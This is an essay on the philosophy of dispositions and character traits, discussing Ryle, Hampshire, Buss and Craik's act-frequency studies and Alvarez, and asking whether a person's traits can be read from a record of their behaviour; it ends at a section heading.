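# Whether an agent's dispositions can be read from its behaviour

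## What it means to ascribe a disposition to an agent

A disposition is a property of a thing or an agent that consists in how it would respond in certain conditions, or that people identify by that response. Examples include the fragility of glass, the solubility of sugar in water, and a person's honesty, vanity or shyness. Employers hire people and friends confide in them on the basis of such traits, and the usual evidence for a trait is what the person has done. Philosophers disagree about what ascribing a trait to someone implies beyond that evidence, and about whether any amount of conduct could justify the ascription.

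People can use words for dispositions well without being able to explain what it means to ascribe one. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle observed that teachers, magistrates, employers and lovers can answer everyday questions about the character of the people they deal with, and can correct their own mistakes. Few of them could state the rules by which they apply "careful" or "vain". Ryle compared them to people who know their way around their own parish but cannot draw a map of it.

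### The fragile glass

The standard example of a disposition is the fragility of a drinking glass, which is fragile even if it stands in a cupboard for fifty years and never breaks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that an object need not actually do anything to have its dispositions, so two objects can differ only in what they would do. This makes dispositions look odd beside properties such as size and shape, and the philosopher Nelson Goodman called them "ethereal".

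The stimulus condition of a disposition is the circumstance in which one expects the disposition to show itself, here a blow. Its manifestation is the response by which it shows itself, here breaking. Mumford (1998), in *Dispositions*, connects both terms with a conditional sentence: if someone drops the glass, it will break. The if-clause identifies the stimulus and the main clause the manifestation. In general form, with C for the stimulus condition and M for the manifestation:

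*x is disposed to M in C if and only if x would M if C were the case.*

Philosophers call this the simple conditional analysis. Its right-hand side is a counterfactual conditional, a statement of what would happen if something were the case, whether or not it is. The analysis has apparent counterexamples. For instance, a glass in thick packing seems to stay fragile, though a blow would not break it. But the formula is close enough to show what kind of claim we make when we call a glass fragile.

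The word "fragile" specifies neither the stimulus nor the manifestation in the conditional, and both are hard to fill in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a blow is one stimulus, but twisting and shaking might count too, and that a fragile house of cards collapses where a cup would shatter. Most metaphysicians accept that a single disposition can be multi-track, meaning that it has many pairs of stimulus and manifestation. Character traits are plainly multi-track if any dispositions are. Politeness, in Ryle's example, is an inclination to pass the salt when someone wants it and to perform a thousand other courtesies.

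The causal basis of a disposition is the property because of which an object has it. For the glass's fragility, this is presumably something in its molecular structure. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, define the causal basis more exactly as the property that, together with the stimulus, is causally sufficient for the manifestation or, if the disposition is probabilistic, for the relevant chance of it. Philosophers still dispute whether fragility is this structure itself or the further property of having some structure that meets this definition. The causal basis of a person's honesty is presumably some state of the brain, but people called each other honest for centuries without knowing anything about brains.

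### Traits, acts, moods and habits

A trait is a lasting disposition of an agent. Character traits are those for which the agent can deserve praise or blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Character* gives a preference for coffee over tea as an example of a trait that is ordinarily not a character trait. Character traits involve feeling as well as conduct. Courage, for example, depends partly on how much fear a person feels.

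People behave less regularly than glasses do, so the conditional must be looser for them. Doris (2002), in *Character and Consistency*, a chapter of his book *Lack of Character*, proposes that someone who has a trait will behave in the relevant way, in the relevant conditions, with a probability markedly above chance. He concedes that "markedly above chance" is imprecise and thinks the right figure varies with the trait and the person. On this reading, one lie does not show that a person lacks honesty. Webber (2013), in *Character, Attitude and Disposition*, questions this model of stimulus and response, arguing that many traits are not properly understood as dispositions to react with a certain behaviour.

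A single act is poor evidence of a trait because the same act can come about in many ways. Ryle imagines a drunkard playing chess who makes the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan. The spectators look beyond the move itself and put it down to luck if most of his other moves break the rules or have no point, and if he would probably not repeat it in the same position, would not applaud it in another player, and could not explain it.

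Moods differ from traits in how long they last and how much of a person's behaviour they affect. The homesick man, another of Ryle's examples, cannot help thinking of home, resists any suggestion that he stay longer and is half-hearted about recreations he usually enjoys. His mood affects nearly everything he does, but it may end once he has a train ticket home. Psychologists draw a similar line between traits and states. Fleeson and Jayawickreme's *Whole Trait Theory*, which the philosophy paper *Against Reductivist Character Realism* discusses at length, treats an evening of talkative, energetic conduct as a state and locates the trait in how a person's states are distributed over a longer time.

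Habits and traits such as vanity or a sense of justice both last, so Ryle distinguishes them by how the person acts. Someone who acts from sheer force of habit always does the same thing in similar circumstances, whether or not he is paying attention. He does not try to improve on it and may not know afterwards that he did it. Someone who acts from ambition pays attention to what he is doing, and an observer can sensibly call the act shrewd or stupid. Ryle thought the boundary was gradual, writing that kindliness shades into politeness and politeness into drill.

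### The cashier

Suppose a cashier works at a till under a camera. The till logs every sum a customer hands over, so she would have to falsify the log to pocket an overpayment. Forty customers have overpaid her, and she has returned the difference every time.

The cashier may be honest, she may be afraid of the camera, or she may not know how to falsify the till and would keep the money if she did. More than one of these could be true at once, since an honest person may also dislike cameras, but each on its own would explain her record equally well. The explanations differ only in what they imply she would do if the shop were different.

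| Circumstance | She is honest | She fears the camera | She cannot falsify the till |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shop as it is | returns the money | returns the money | returns the money |
| The camera is off | returns the money | keeps it | returns the money |
| The camera is on and a colleague has shown her how to falsify the log | returns the money | returns the money | keeps it |

A little probability theory makes the difficulty exact. If each hypothesis makes it certain that she returns the money in the shop as it is, the probability of forty returns is 1 on every one of them. Bayes's rule then gives

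*P(honest | record) / P(fears camera | record) = P(honest) / P(fears camera),*

so whatever odds an observer gave before the first overpayment, the same odds hold after the fortieth. Four hundred returns under the same camera would not move them either. The record is far from worthless, though. Had she decided each case by the toss of a coin, the chance of forty returns in a row would have been (1/2)^40, or less than one in a trillion. The observer can be very sure that something keeps her returning the money and have no better idea than before of what it is.

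Aristotle thought that most people "avoid what is base because of the penalties, not because it is disgraceful", a remark that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016) quotes in discussing how rare virtue is. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case. A man named Chester wants to molest children and would do it if he thought he could get away with it, but he never does because a police station faces the playground. His conduct gives no ground for blame or punishment, but the entry holds that he is still to blame for being the kind of person who would do it.

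The hypothesis about the till instead concerns an ability, which is what an agent can do if it tries. Ryle uses rowing to distinguish abilities from motives. A man may be fond of rowing but bad at it, and two equally good oarsmen may row for different reasons, one for the sport and the other for his health. Similarly, the cashier who cannot falsify the log has a thief's motive but lacks the skill.

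Another possibility is that a strict employer drilled her until returning money became a habit. Or she might resemble Ryle's hotel-keeper, who trains himself to be considerate and honest solely to increase his income. Switching off a camera might not expose him, because he might be honest even when unwatched, so long as he believed that honesty was profitable.

### What "behaviour" can mean

Whether anyone can read the cashier's disposition from her behaviour depends on what counts as her behaviour. In the narrow sense, it is what people have observed her do so far, which is forty returns at one till. A behavioural summary states what an agent has done and how often, without claiming what it would do or why. In the wide sense, her behaviour is everything she would do in any circumstance, including the many that will never arise.

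Given the narrow sense, the question is whether a sample of an agent's behaviour supports a conclusion about its behaviour outside the sample, or about the source of that behaviour. The answer will depend on the sample. Forty returns on camera are weaker evidence than ten returns in ten different settings, some of them dark.

In the wide sense, behaviour includes everything an agent would ever do, and no one could collect all that evidence. The question is then whether two agents could match in everything they would ever do and still differ in their traits. Someone who thinks they could not holds that behaviour in this sense fixes the trait, but can consistently accept that an observer with a finite record will often get the trait wrong. People often talk past each other because they confuse what fixes a trait with what a record can establish, as when one person denies that the record settles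 whether someone is honest and another insists that honesty is only a matter of what a person would do.

In either sense, one can describe behaviour as movements or as intentional actions, meaning things an agent does for a reason, under a description the agent would recognise. Ryle noted that a bird that migrates may move in exactly the same way as one that flies south, with no difference in aerodynamics or physiology but a large difference in biology. Similarly, when the cashier slides a banknote across the counter, she could be returning an overpayment, giving ordinary change or paying off a friend. She might also act honestly by sliding a note, typing a message or staying silent, which have no movement in common.

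If behaviour means bodily movements, the question is whether someone who knew only how a cashier's hands and the banknotes moved could work out that she was honest. This is a severe test, and it is unclear whether anyone has ever judged a person's character that way. If behaviour means intentional actions, the test is much easier, perhaps too easy. An observer who writes "she gave it back because it was the customer's" has already included most of the answer in the description, and it remains to be explained how he knew that this was her reason. Even "she returned an overpayment" assumes that she knew the customer had paid too much.

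### What a trait is and how anyone finds out

Striking a glass can show whether it is fragile, but being fragile does not consist in having broken when struck. A chemist might reach the same verdict from the structure of the material alone. An account of what a trait is and an account of how people detect it are likewise separate, though each can give reason to revise the other.

Doris leaves the analysis of dispositions to metaphysicians and asks what evidence should license ascribing one. If someone is gregarious at parties where almost everyone is gregarious, her conduct is weak evidence that she is an extravert, because the party explains it. Better evidence comes from situations Doris calls diagnostic, which are unfavourable enough to the conduct that the person's own disposition explains it better than the setting does. If nearly every cashier in the chain returns overpayments under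 the camera, the cashier's forty returns are weak evidence about her in particular. This point concerns only the evidence, since every cashier in the chain might in fact be honest, and Doris allows that a whole population could share a trait.

Even if traits exist, people may not be good at spotting them. The paper *In Defense of Ordinary Moral Character Judgment* gives one reason for doubt, drawn from the philosopher Christian Miller. On Miller's theory, people do have stable traits, but the traditional virtues and vices are rare, and most people's traits are morally mixed. An observer who sorts cashiers into the honest and the dishonest would then be wrong about most of them, even though each has a stable disposition.

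Philosophers who agree that traits are real may also disagree about what they are. Miller identifies a trait with a cluster of narrower dispositions to form certain beliefs and desires, such as the honest cashier's tendency to think of the extra money as the customer's and to want him to have it. *Against Reductivist Character Realism* reverses the explanation, arguing that she forms those beliefs and desires because she is honest.

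The main accounts of traits differ over what, if anything, is missing from her record. Stuart Hampshire held that to call her honest is to sum up what she has done, so the record may be too short or too narrow, but no other kind of fact is missing. Ryle took the word to concern what she would do, so the record lacks her conduct in circumstances that have not come up. He granted that an ascription goes beyond what observers have seen, but held that "this going beyond is not a going behind". David Lewis and others tie a disposition to a property that causes its manifestations, and they would say that the record leaves out whatever in her caused the forty returns. Others think of a trait as a way of acting for reasons, and they would want to know what reasons she saw for giving the money back. Interpretationists hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be best understood as having them, given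 all of one's behaviour, and by that standard forty returns at one till are a very small part of what there is to interpret.

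## Traits as summaries of past conduct

Stuart Hampshire argued in "Dispositions" (1953) that someone who calls a man generous is summing up how the man has so far behaved, thought and felt. In *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, the psychologists Buss and Craik (1983) quote his statement that "generous" is "so far the right word to summarize the general trend" of the man's "conduct and calculations". On this view, ascribing a trait makes a claim about the person's past, and an observer who knew all of that past would have nothing left to learn about the person's character.

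The view fits the way people argue about character. If two friends disagree about whether a third is generous, one may recall that he paid for everybody's dinner, and the other that he slipped away before the collection for a colleague's leaving present. Hampshire thought that such a dispute could end only in "a balancing of one set of actual incidents against another". He accepted that a trend can have exceptions, and he held that judging someone's character requires studying the person for a long time.

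The summary view also allows for changes of character. If a man was generous at forty and is mean at sixty, we need not conclude that he was never generous. Hampshire denied that ascribing a trait to someone is making a prediction, though he granted that the speaker normally implies that the person's character is "so far continuing the same".

Fragility seems to differ from character traits. A glass can be fragile without ever having broken, but it would be odd to call a man generous if he had never given anything away, never wanted to, and never felt sorry that he could not. Because of this difference, Hampshire kept the word "disposition" for traits such as generosity and called being magnetised, or soluble in acid, "causal properties". Alvarez (2017), in *Are Character Traits Dispositions?*, notes that this is far from current usage, in which philosophers treat properties like solubility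 as the model dispositions.

The word "calculations" strengthens the view because it lets the summary include what a person thought as well as what she did. If the cashier who has returned forty overpayments under a camera is honest, she presumably thought each time that the money was the customer's, whereas if she is afraid, she presumably thought about the camera. These are differences in what has already happened, so Hampshire can distinguish the honest cashier from the frightened one without asking what either would do unwatched. He can say that the record of forty returns is incomplete simply because nobody wrote down what she was thinking. But then someone watching the camera footage cannot compile the summary that would show whether she is honest.

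### A procedure for counting acts

Buss and Craik turned Hampshire's idea into a method of measuring personality, the act frequency approach, in a series of papers between 1980 and 1985. On their definition, "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary has performed many arrogant acts over a period of observation, relative to a norm for acts of that kind. If N(x, D, T) is the number of acts of kind D that person x performed during period T, then:

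*x has trait D over T if and only if N(x, D, T) is high relative to the norm for D.*

The definition is of little use until someone specifies which acts are of kind D. Acts that show the same trait may not look alike. For example, taking charge after an accident and choosing the evening's television programme can both be dominant. Buss and Craik's method therefore uses the judgements of ordinary speakers. One group names acts that would show the trait, and another rates how typical of the trait each act is. Researchers then count how many of the acts a person performs over a period and compare the total with other people's.

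The ratings are based on an idea from the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who argued that everyday categories have clear central members and doubtful marginal ones. A sparrow, for example, is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Judges likewise rated forbidding someone to leave the room as a very good example of dominance, and walking ahead of everybody else as a poor one.

By 1983 Buss and Craik had lists of 100 acts for each of six traits: dominance, submissiveness, agreeableness, quarrelsomeness, gregariousness and aloofness. Students struggled to think of aloof acts, so a panel of experts supplied eleven of the hundred. In *The act frequency analysis of interpersonal dispositions*, Buss and Craik (1981) found an anomaly with submissiveness that led them to discuss how psychologists should conceive of that trait. In *Why Not Measure That Trait?*, Buss and Craik (1985) proposed using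 the acts that belong to a trait to help decide which of the thousands of trait words deserve psychologists' attention.

Under this definition, if every cashier in the country returned every overpayment, none of them would be honest, because none would return more than the norm for cashiers. Doris, by contrast, allowed that a whole population could share a trait. Buss and Craik could take the norm from a wider population or an earlier one, but then who counts as honest would depend on which population they chose, and the idea of a summary gives no basis for choosing. Hampshire's version avoids this problem because he weighs a person's generous acts against the same person's mean ones.

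### The dominance studies

Buss and Craik first examined dominance in this way. In *The frequency concept of disposition* (1980), they asked 75 undergraduates to think of the three most dominant people they knew of their own sex and write down five acts that would show their dominance, then do the same for the opposite sex. Buss and Craik added some acts from existing questionnaires and removed duplicates and general remarks such as "She tends to monopolize conversations", which left a list of 100 acts.

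Another 79 people, 57 students and 22 psychologists or psychology graduate students, rated each act from 1 to 7 as an example of dominance. The fifteen acts they rated highest include issuing orders that got a group organised, telling someone to get off the phone, and controlling the outcome of a meeting without the others being aware of it. The averaged ratings had a reliability of .95 out of a possible 1. Individual raters agreed much less. In their 1983 paper, Buss and Craik report an average agreement of .20 between two raters of dominance. People seem to share an idea of dominance, but it emerges clearly only in the average of many people's ratings.

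In the main study, 83 other students filled in two standard dominance questionnaires, from the California Psychological Inventory (CPI) and the Personality Research Form (PRF), and rated their own dominance on a seven-point scale. A week later they ticked which of the 100 acts they had ever performed. All three measures predicted single acts poorly. The average correlation between a student's score and whether the student had performed a given act was .16 for the CPI, .20 for the PRF and .10 for the self-rating, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

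Buss and Craik then sorted the acts by typicality into four groups of 25 and counted how many acts in each group a student had performed. The correlations between these counts and the three measures of dominance were as follows.

| Acts counted | Men: CPI | Men: PRF | Men: self-rating | Women: CPI | Women: PRF | Women: self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 most typical | .48 | .67 | .25 | .31 | .47 | .31 |
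| Next 25 | .32 | .45 | .26 | .21 | .31 | .15 |
| Next 25 | .26 | .42 | .04 | .31 | .48 | .27 |
| 25 least typical | .14 | .33 | .29 | .05 | .26 | .12 |

Among the men, counts of the most typical acts match the questionnaires best, and the match gets steadily worse as the acts become less typical. Among the women, the third group of acts breaks this pattern, but the most typical acts still match better than the least typical. The men's ratings of themselves show no such pattern. The authors acknowledge that some of the improvement over single acts is statistically expected when many items are added together.

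This is reasonable evidence that people understand "dominant" by reference to central examples, but weaker evidence that dominance is a frequency of acts. The students described themselves in a questionnaire and again a week later in a list of acts, so students with mistaken pictures of themselves could have produced a high correlation. The researchers also correlated the questionnaires with the number of different acts a student had ever performed, but their definition calls for the frequency of acts over a fixed period. Buss and Craik said that field studies of observed behaviour were "urgently needed".

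Buss and Craik's 1983 paper also compares all six traits. An established model of personality arranges trait words in a circle, with opposites facing each other, so dominance and submissiveness should correlate at −1. When 100 students reported their acts, the correlation between the most typical dominant and submissive acts was only −.13. The correlation was also −.13 for gregariousness and aloofness, and −.11 for agreeableness and quarrelsomeness. Buss and Craik warn that a general readiness to tick "yes" may have raised all the figures. If the result is even roughly right, though, a person can have a high count for two opposite traits at once. She might give orders at work and apologise often at home, for example, but most speakers would hesitate to call her both dominant and submissive without saying where each word applies.

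### Opportunities, explanations and motives

Two people can have equal counts even if one had far more opportunities. Suppose one cashier received forty overpayments and returned them all, while another received four hundred and returned forty. Both have a count of forty, so the count alone does not determine what share of opportunities a person takes. Buss and Craik accept this feature of their method. They would judge a young bus driver and an elderly business executive equally dominant if both performed the same number of dominant acts in the same time, however different their lives.

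Hampshire can easily answer the case of the two cashiers, because the 360 overpayments that the second one kept count as evidence on the other side. Buss and Craik can answer it by breaking the count down by situation. They illustrate this with an invented family in which the mother performs 63 unpleasant acts, such as yelling or teasing, during a period of observation. She directs 24 of these at the brother and only 3 at the younger sister, a difference that the total does not show. If such differences are stable, an observer can use them to predict how the mother will act when she is next alone with either child.

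Buss and Craik concede that detailed knowledge of this kind might justify moving from Hampshire's view to Ryle's, on which a trait is what someone would do in given circumstances. They may concede more than the objection requires, because it is still a fact about the past that the mother yelled at one child eight times as often as at another. The observer goes beyond a summary only when he draws a conclusion about circumstances she has not met, such as the arrival of a new baby. He also cannot use a breakdown of past acts to judge someone who has had no opportunity to show the trait.

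Another objection is that a summary of acts does not explain them. If being dominant is just having issued many commands and done similar things, then "she issued the command because she is dominant" explains the command partly by itself. Buss and Craik agree, and regard this as a merit of their approach. They wrote in 1980 that the regularities trait words describe "call for rather than afford explanation". They compare dominance with the brittleness of a glass. Molecular structure explains why the glass shattered, and genes or social roles might explain why someone took charge after an accident.

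This position is coherent, but it conflicts with everyday speech, in which people say that someone gave the money because he is generous. A defender of the summary view can accept part of what they mean. The remark indicates that the gift was in character, so the listener need not suspect a bribe or a bet, and removing that suspicion is a modest kind of explanation.

Prediction is harder to fit into the view that traits are summaries. Buss and Craik expect someone who has performed more dominant acts than another person this week to do so next week as well, on grounds they call "actuarial". An insurer can likewise predict that young drivers will have more accidents without knowing why, but then can't tell which changes on the roads will make the tables useless. Someone who has only counted the cashier's returns also can't tell whether they will continue when the camera breaks.

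The objection from motives bears most directly on whether behaviour reveals character. Buss and Craik take it largely from the philosopher William Alston. A man who always tries to dominate others may fear what would happen if anyone else were in control, or he may want reassurance of his own worth. In 1983 they gave a sharper version. Person A performs many dominant acts in a week and person B performs few. But B may have a strong need to dominate that an even stronger fear of rejection holds in check, while A may have little wish to dominate and suffer badly from a job that demands it. If "dominant" refers to the need, counting acts ranks the two in the wrong order. Some of the experts in the 1980 study found it hard to rate the acts because each one could express many different motives.

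Single acts are ambiguous. For example, judges rated it highly typical of submissiveness to walk out of a shop knowing that one had been shortchanged. A customer might do this because he is afraid to complain or because he is late for a train. In *Acts and dispositions*, Angleitner and Demtröder (1988) repeated the rating procedure in Germany with translated acts, and judges rated many of the acts highly typical of more than one trait.

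Adding up varied acts helps with part of this. If the customer also apologises repeatedly for a small mistake and always lets his partner choose the film, trains are unlikely to explain all of it. But this works only for motives that come and go. Ryle's hotel-keeper, who is honest for the sake of his income, could perform a hundred different honest acts from that same motive, and observing more acts, or more varied ones, would not reveal it.

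Alternatively, researchers could include the motive in the description of the act. Some of the nominated acts already include it, such as flattering a woman "in order to get his way". Buss and Craik also say that an act, as observers perceive it, involves style, intensity and context as well as movement. But anyone counting such acts must first judge the motive, so the count reflects their reading of the person and cannot serve as independent evidence for it.

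### Who keeps the count

Even if a trait were only a frequency of acts, someone would have to observe the acts. Buss and Craik listed several methods, including devices that beep at random moments to prompt people to write down what they are doing, but researchers have often relied on memory. For *Structure of Act-Report Data* (1989), for example, Botwin and Buss collected retrospective self-reports and observers' reports on twenty kinds of act from 59 dating couples. The psychologist Jack Block, a critic of the approach, objected in 1989 that this practice assumes the reports are accurate.

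In *Do People Know How They Behave?*, Gosling, John and colleagues (1998) tested the assumption. Ninety business students took part in a 40-minute group discussion and then reported how often they had performed each of a set of acts. Observers later counted the same acts on videotape. These conditions favoured accurate recall, since the discussion was short and had just ended, whereas act reports usually cover months or a lifetime.

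Agreement between the students and the observers varied greatly from one act to another. Much of the variation depended on how visible, common and desirable the act was, and which broad area of personality it belonged to. On average the students erred in their own favour, and narcissistic students did so more. The videotapes give some reason to doubt laypeople's strong belief, documented in *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (Vazire and Mehl, 2008), that each person is the best expert on himself.

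Gosling and colleagues describe a study by Ozer and Buss (1991) in which husbands and wives reported on the previous three months. The spouses agreed fairly well about acts of extraversion, such as dancing in front of a crowd, but rather little about acts of agreeableness, such as letting someone take a parking space. This is discouraging for anyone interested in moral character, because kindness and honesty are presumably more like agreeableness than extraversion.

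The videotape is not reliable in every case, because some acts are partly defined by their purpose. Gosling and colleagues contrast sitting at the head of the table, which anyone can see, with appearing cooperative in order to get one's way. A student may know that he did the latter while the observers saw only cooperation. An extreme example from the dominance list is controlling a meeting without the others being aware of it. If a person does this well, the others will not count it. The person knows the purpose of such acts better than observers do, but also has more reason to misreport it.

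### Traits that nobody has shown

A philosopher can reject the idea that a trait is only a summary and still accept what Alvarez calls Dependence, the claim that a person has a character trait only if he has manifested it in action, thought or feeling. On her view, he can still have the trait when he is not manifesting it, so a generous man is still generous when asleep. But she does not think one manifestation is enough, and she doubts that someone who acts courageously once and never again shows any sign of courage is a courageous person.

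If Dependence is true, traits differ from the fragility of glass. Alvarez also draws a practical consequence for stereotypes. Statistics about a nation or a sex are often badly flawed, but even accurate ones would not justify ascribing a trait to an individual member, because that person must have shown the trait to have it.

The philosopher Richard Brandt, who took character traits to be lasting wants and aversions, thought that a person could be courageous even if he had led too sheltered a life to be tested. Alvarez argues that the only relevant evidence for such courage would be that the person had displayed related characteristics, such as fearlessness, independence or integrity, in his actions or in psychological tests. On her view, the case therefore supports Dependence after all.

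Her reply is not entirely convincing, because it concerns how people could find out about the man's courage, whereas Dependence concerns what it takes to be courageous. Even if all the evidence came from things he had done, he might still have been courageous had he not done them. It is also unclear why displaying integrity should count as displaying courage. If a person can display a trait by displaying related ones, Dependence rules out very little.

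Christian Miller criticises the summary view on similar grounds in *Character and Moral Psychology* (2014), arguing that someone might have a hero's character but live in a place where no emergency ever calls for heroism. Mumford discusses a related example from A. Wright, about a person who has never been in circumstances that called for bravery, or who was drunk when she was, and asks whether there is any fact about her bravery at all. Alvarez answers that this woman lacks bravery, even if she would have acted bravely when sober and put to the test, because being capable of courage is not the same as being courageous.

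The distinction between being capable of courage and being courageous fits many cases. A lifeboat crew needs recruits who will go out in a storm, and a selector can look for people capable of courage without calling any of them courageous yet. People also tend to give medals for what someone did, not for what she would have done. But "capable" is a weak word for the untested woman in Wright's example, who by hypothesis *would* act bravely. A timid man may be capable of courage in the sense that he could act bravely with enormous effort, even if he is certain never to make that effort. The woman has something he lacks, and Miller can reasonably say that "courage" is the ordinary name for it.

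Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as a manifestation. If only outward acts count, Dependence looks false. Chester refrains from molesting children only because of the police station, so he has a vicious character without having done anything. A shy man who forces himself to talk to strangers at every party performs many gregarious acts but is still shy. Neither case is a counterexample to Alvarez's view, because she counts Chester's desires and the shy man's discomfort as manifestations. They need not be counterexamples to Hampshire's view either, since he included thoughts and feelings in his summary. For traits such as envy, in which feeling is central, Dependence is close to obvious, because it is hard to see how someone who had never felt envy could be envious.

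It is less clear for courage which thoughts and feelings should count. The sheltered man may read about a shipwreck and imagine himself rowing out to the survivors, but cowards have such daydreams too. His daydream presumably manifests courage only if it comes from his courage and not from vanity or boredom. Saying this requires some idea of what his courage is apart from the episodes in which he shows it, and the summary view does not provide one.

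Including inner episodes also makes no difference when a person has had none. Suppose someone copies a brave lifeboatman atom for atom while he is asleep, and the copy dies without waking. The copy has never done, thought or felt anything, though he would have gone out with the boat if a storm had woken him. According to Dependence, the copy was never brave. Anyone who thinks he was must hold that a person can have courage before it has shown in any action, thought or feeling, either because of what he would do or because of the state of his brain.

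## Ryle's account of traits as what a person would do

Gilbert Ryle's account lets us call the copied lifeboatman brave even though he never woke, because the word concerns what he would have done in a storm. In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle treated vanity, patriotism, knowing French and believing that the earth is round in much the same way. He was arguing against the idea that such words refer to private events that cause what people do.

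### Hidden causes of conduct

Ryle rejected what he called the "official doctrine", which he traced chiefly to Descartes. It holds that everyone has a public history of their body and a private history of their mind. Only the person concerned can observe the private history, and words such as "hoping" and "intending" refer to events in it or to tendencies for such events to occur. If so, an onlooker can only guess at someone's character from the movements of their body. Ryle thought the doctrine must be wrong because people judge each other's character every day and generally get it right.

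Ryle diagnosed a category mistake, the error of treating one kind of thing as if it belonged to another. *The Concept of Mind* illustrates this with a visitor to Oxford who has seen the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has seen is organised. Someone makes a similar mistake if he has watched a man boast, court famous people and change the subject when others are praised, and then asks where the man's vanity is, as if it were something apart from this behaviour.

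Ryle denied that a feeling of vanity comes just before each boast and causes it, which a defender of the official doctrine might propose. A vain man resents being ignored and cheers up when his rivals fail, but he is usually the last to know that he is vain. If vanity had its own pang, he would be the first to know. Ryle also imagined a student who works at symbolic logic because it interests him. If his interest consisted of recurring pangs, he would have no motive for the work he did between them, and a keener interest would distract him more from the logic.

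Even if a man reported an itch of vanity before he boasted, this would be weak evidence that the itch caused the boast, because many other things were happening in him at the same time. Yet people do find out each other's motives. Ryle gives the example of a man who leaves a well-paid post for a humble government job, either from patriotism or to escape military service. The man may not explain himself frankly, but his friends can consider whether his conduct on other occasions fits a timid man who hates regimentation, or a man who cares little for money and would give up a great deal to help win the war. His feelings are weaker evidence, since a sentimental man may be moved by a military parade while avoiding military service himself.

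These arguments are persuasive against the view that feelings cause conduct. They do not rule out causes that nobody feels, such as brain states or beliefs stored in memory, and Ryle's later critics have mostly relied on these.

### Inference tickets

Ryle distinguished two ways of explaining why a glass broke. One can say that a stone hit it, which reports an event, or that it was brittle, which states how it would respond to being hit. He thought that "he boasted from vanity" works like "it was brittle". It means that the man boasted on meeting a stranger, and that this fits the law-like proposition that whenever he sees a chance to win other people's admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. Meeting the stranger is still the cause of the boast in the ordinary sense.

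Ryle compared a law of nature to a season ticket because it entitles people who know it to infer one statement of fact from another. A bacteriologist, for example, can infer from a disease that certain bacteria are present. Ryle also called statements about dispositions "inference-tickets", although they mention a particular person or thing and so are not laws. Someone who knows that John Doe has perfect French and hears that he has read a French telegram can conclude that he understood it. People can use such statements to predict what a person will do, work out what he has already done, explain his actions and sometimes change them.

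Ryle's account goes further than a summary of past conduct. An observer who accepts that the cashier is honest can conclude that she would have returned an overpayment last Tuesday, although nobody overpaid that day, and that she would have done so with the camera off. Neither conclusion follows from Hampshire's summary of her forty returns.

A person who has returned money every time she was watched may be disposed to return money in general, or only when she thinks someone is watching. Ryle's account implies that an observer could decide between the two by seeing what she does when she thinks she is alone, but it gives no rule for choosing before that test. Ryle says only that people discover motives by something like induction.

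Ryle's wording sometimes comes close to Hampshire's. He says that one could unpack "vain" as the claim, about the past, that whenever certain sorts of situation have arisen, the man has always or usually tried to make himself prominent. He also says that nobody could have the habit of smoking cigarettes unless people sometimes smoked them. A smoker, unlike a brittle glass, presumably needs a history. The lifeboatman's copy was brave if courage is like brittleness, but not if it is like a smoking habit, and Ryle's examples do not make clear which comparison he would have chosen.

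### Elizabeth Bennet's pride

Ryle called the smoking habit a single-track disposition because a pipe-smoker shows it in nearly the same way each time, by filling, lighting and drawing on his pipe. Most character traits are multi-track. To show the particular pride of Elizabeth Bennet, the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to describe what she did, said, thought and felt in many situations. She could not have captured it in a single sentence of the form "she tends to do this whenever that happens".

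The law-like proposition about admiration and envy is only part of what "vain" means. Ryle also expects a vain man to reject criticism, avoid remembering his failures, daydream about his successes and have a sinking feeling when an eminent person forgets his name. He considers such feelings less direct signs of vanity than the boasts and daydreams.

If a trait shows itself in many ways, a varied record is better evidence than a long one. Ryle describes a skater who insists that the ice will bear his weight but keeps to the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps an eye on the lifebelts. Together, these acts show that he has doubts, whatever he tells other people or himself. Ryle thought that a modest number of varied performances is normally enough to settle beyond reasonable doubt whether, for example, a soldier who hit the bull's-eye can really shoot.

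Some dispositions show before the occasion for them arises. A careful driver has not foreseen a runaway donkey, but his readiness for emergencies shows in how he handles the controls and talks to his passengers on an empty road. The cashier's honesty might also show while the camera is on, for example if she tells a customer that the cheaper brand is just as good. However, Ryle's hotel-keeper might say the same to keep the customer's goodwill.

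Ryle believed that people discover their own lasting motives in much the same way they discover other people's. A person has more evidence about himself, because he remembers his past thoughts and can imagine how he would react to new situations. But he is also more biased, and Ryle thought an impartial and perceptive observer was generally the better judge.

### Whether Ryle was a behaviourist

Ryle correctly predicted that readers would call his book behaviourist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* reports the common view that he argued for philosophical behaviourism to replace Descartes's mind-body dualism. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ryle, Gilbert (1900–76)* (2017), his views led people to call him a "logical behaviourist", which usually means someone who thinks that statements about minds can be translated into statements about behaviour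 and dispositions to behave.

There is evidence for this reading. Ryle wrote that to describe a person's mind is to describe how he conducts parts of his "predominantly public behaviour", and he praised the behaviourist psychologists for helping to discredit the official doctrine. But he thought they were wrong about the mind, both those who held that thinking just consists in making complicated noises and movements and those who held that it goes on privately, out of science's reach. He counted silent arithmetic and daydreams among the exercises of a person's dispositions, though an onlooker could record neither.

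Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, concludes that Ryle was not a behaviourist. Dispositionalism is the view that being in a mental state, such as believing something, is just having certain dispositions. Owens points out that this view amounts to behaviourism only if all the relevant dispositions are dispositions to behave. He thinks the label "behaviourist" was harmful because philosophers who had refuted behaviourism assumed they had also refuted dispositionalism.

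In *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett adds that Ryle was trying to break certain habits of thought about the mind, not to define vanity or wit in terms of inputs and outputs. This seems right, and it matters because several of the objections below are much stronger against someone who offers such definitions than against Ryle.

### Acting from vanity once

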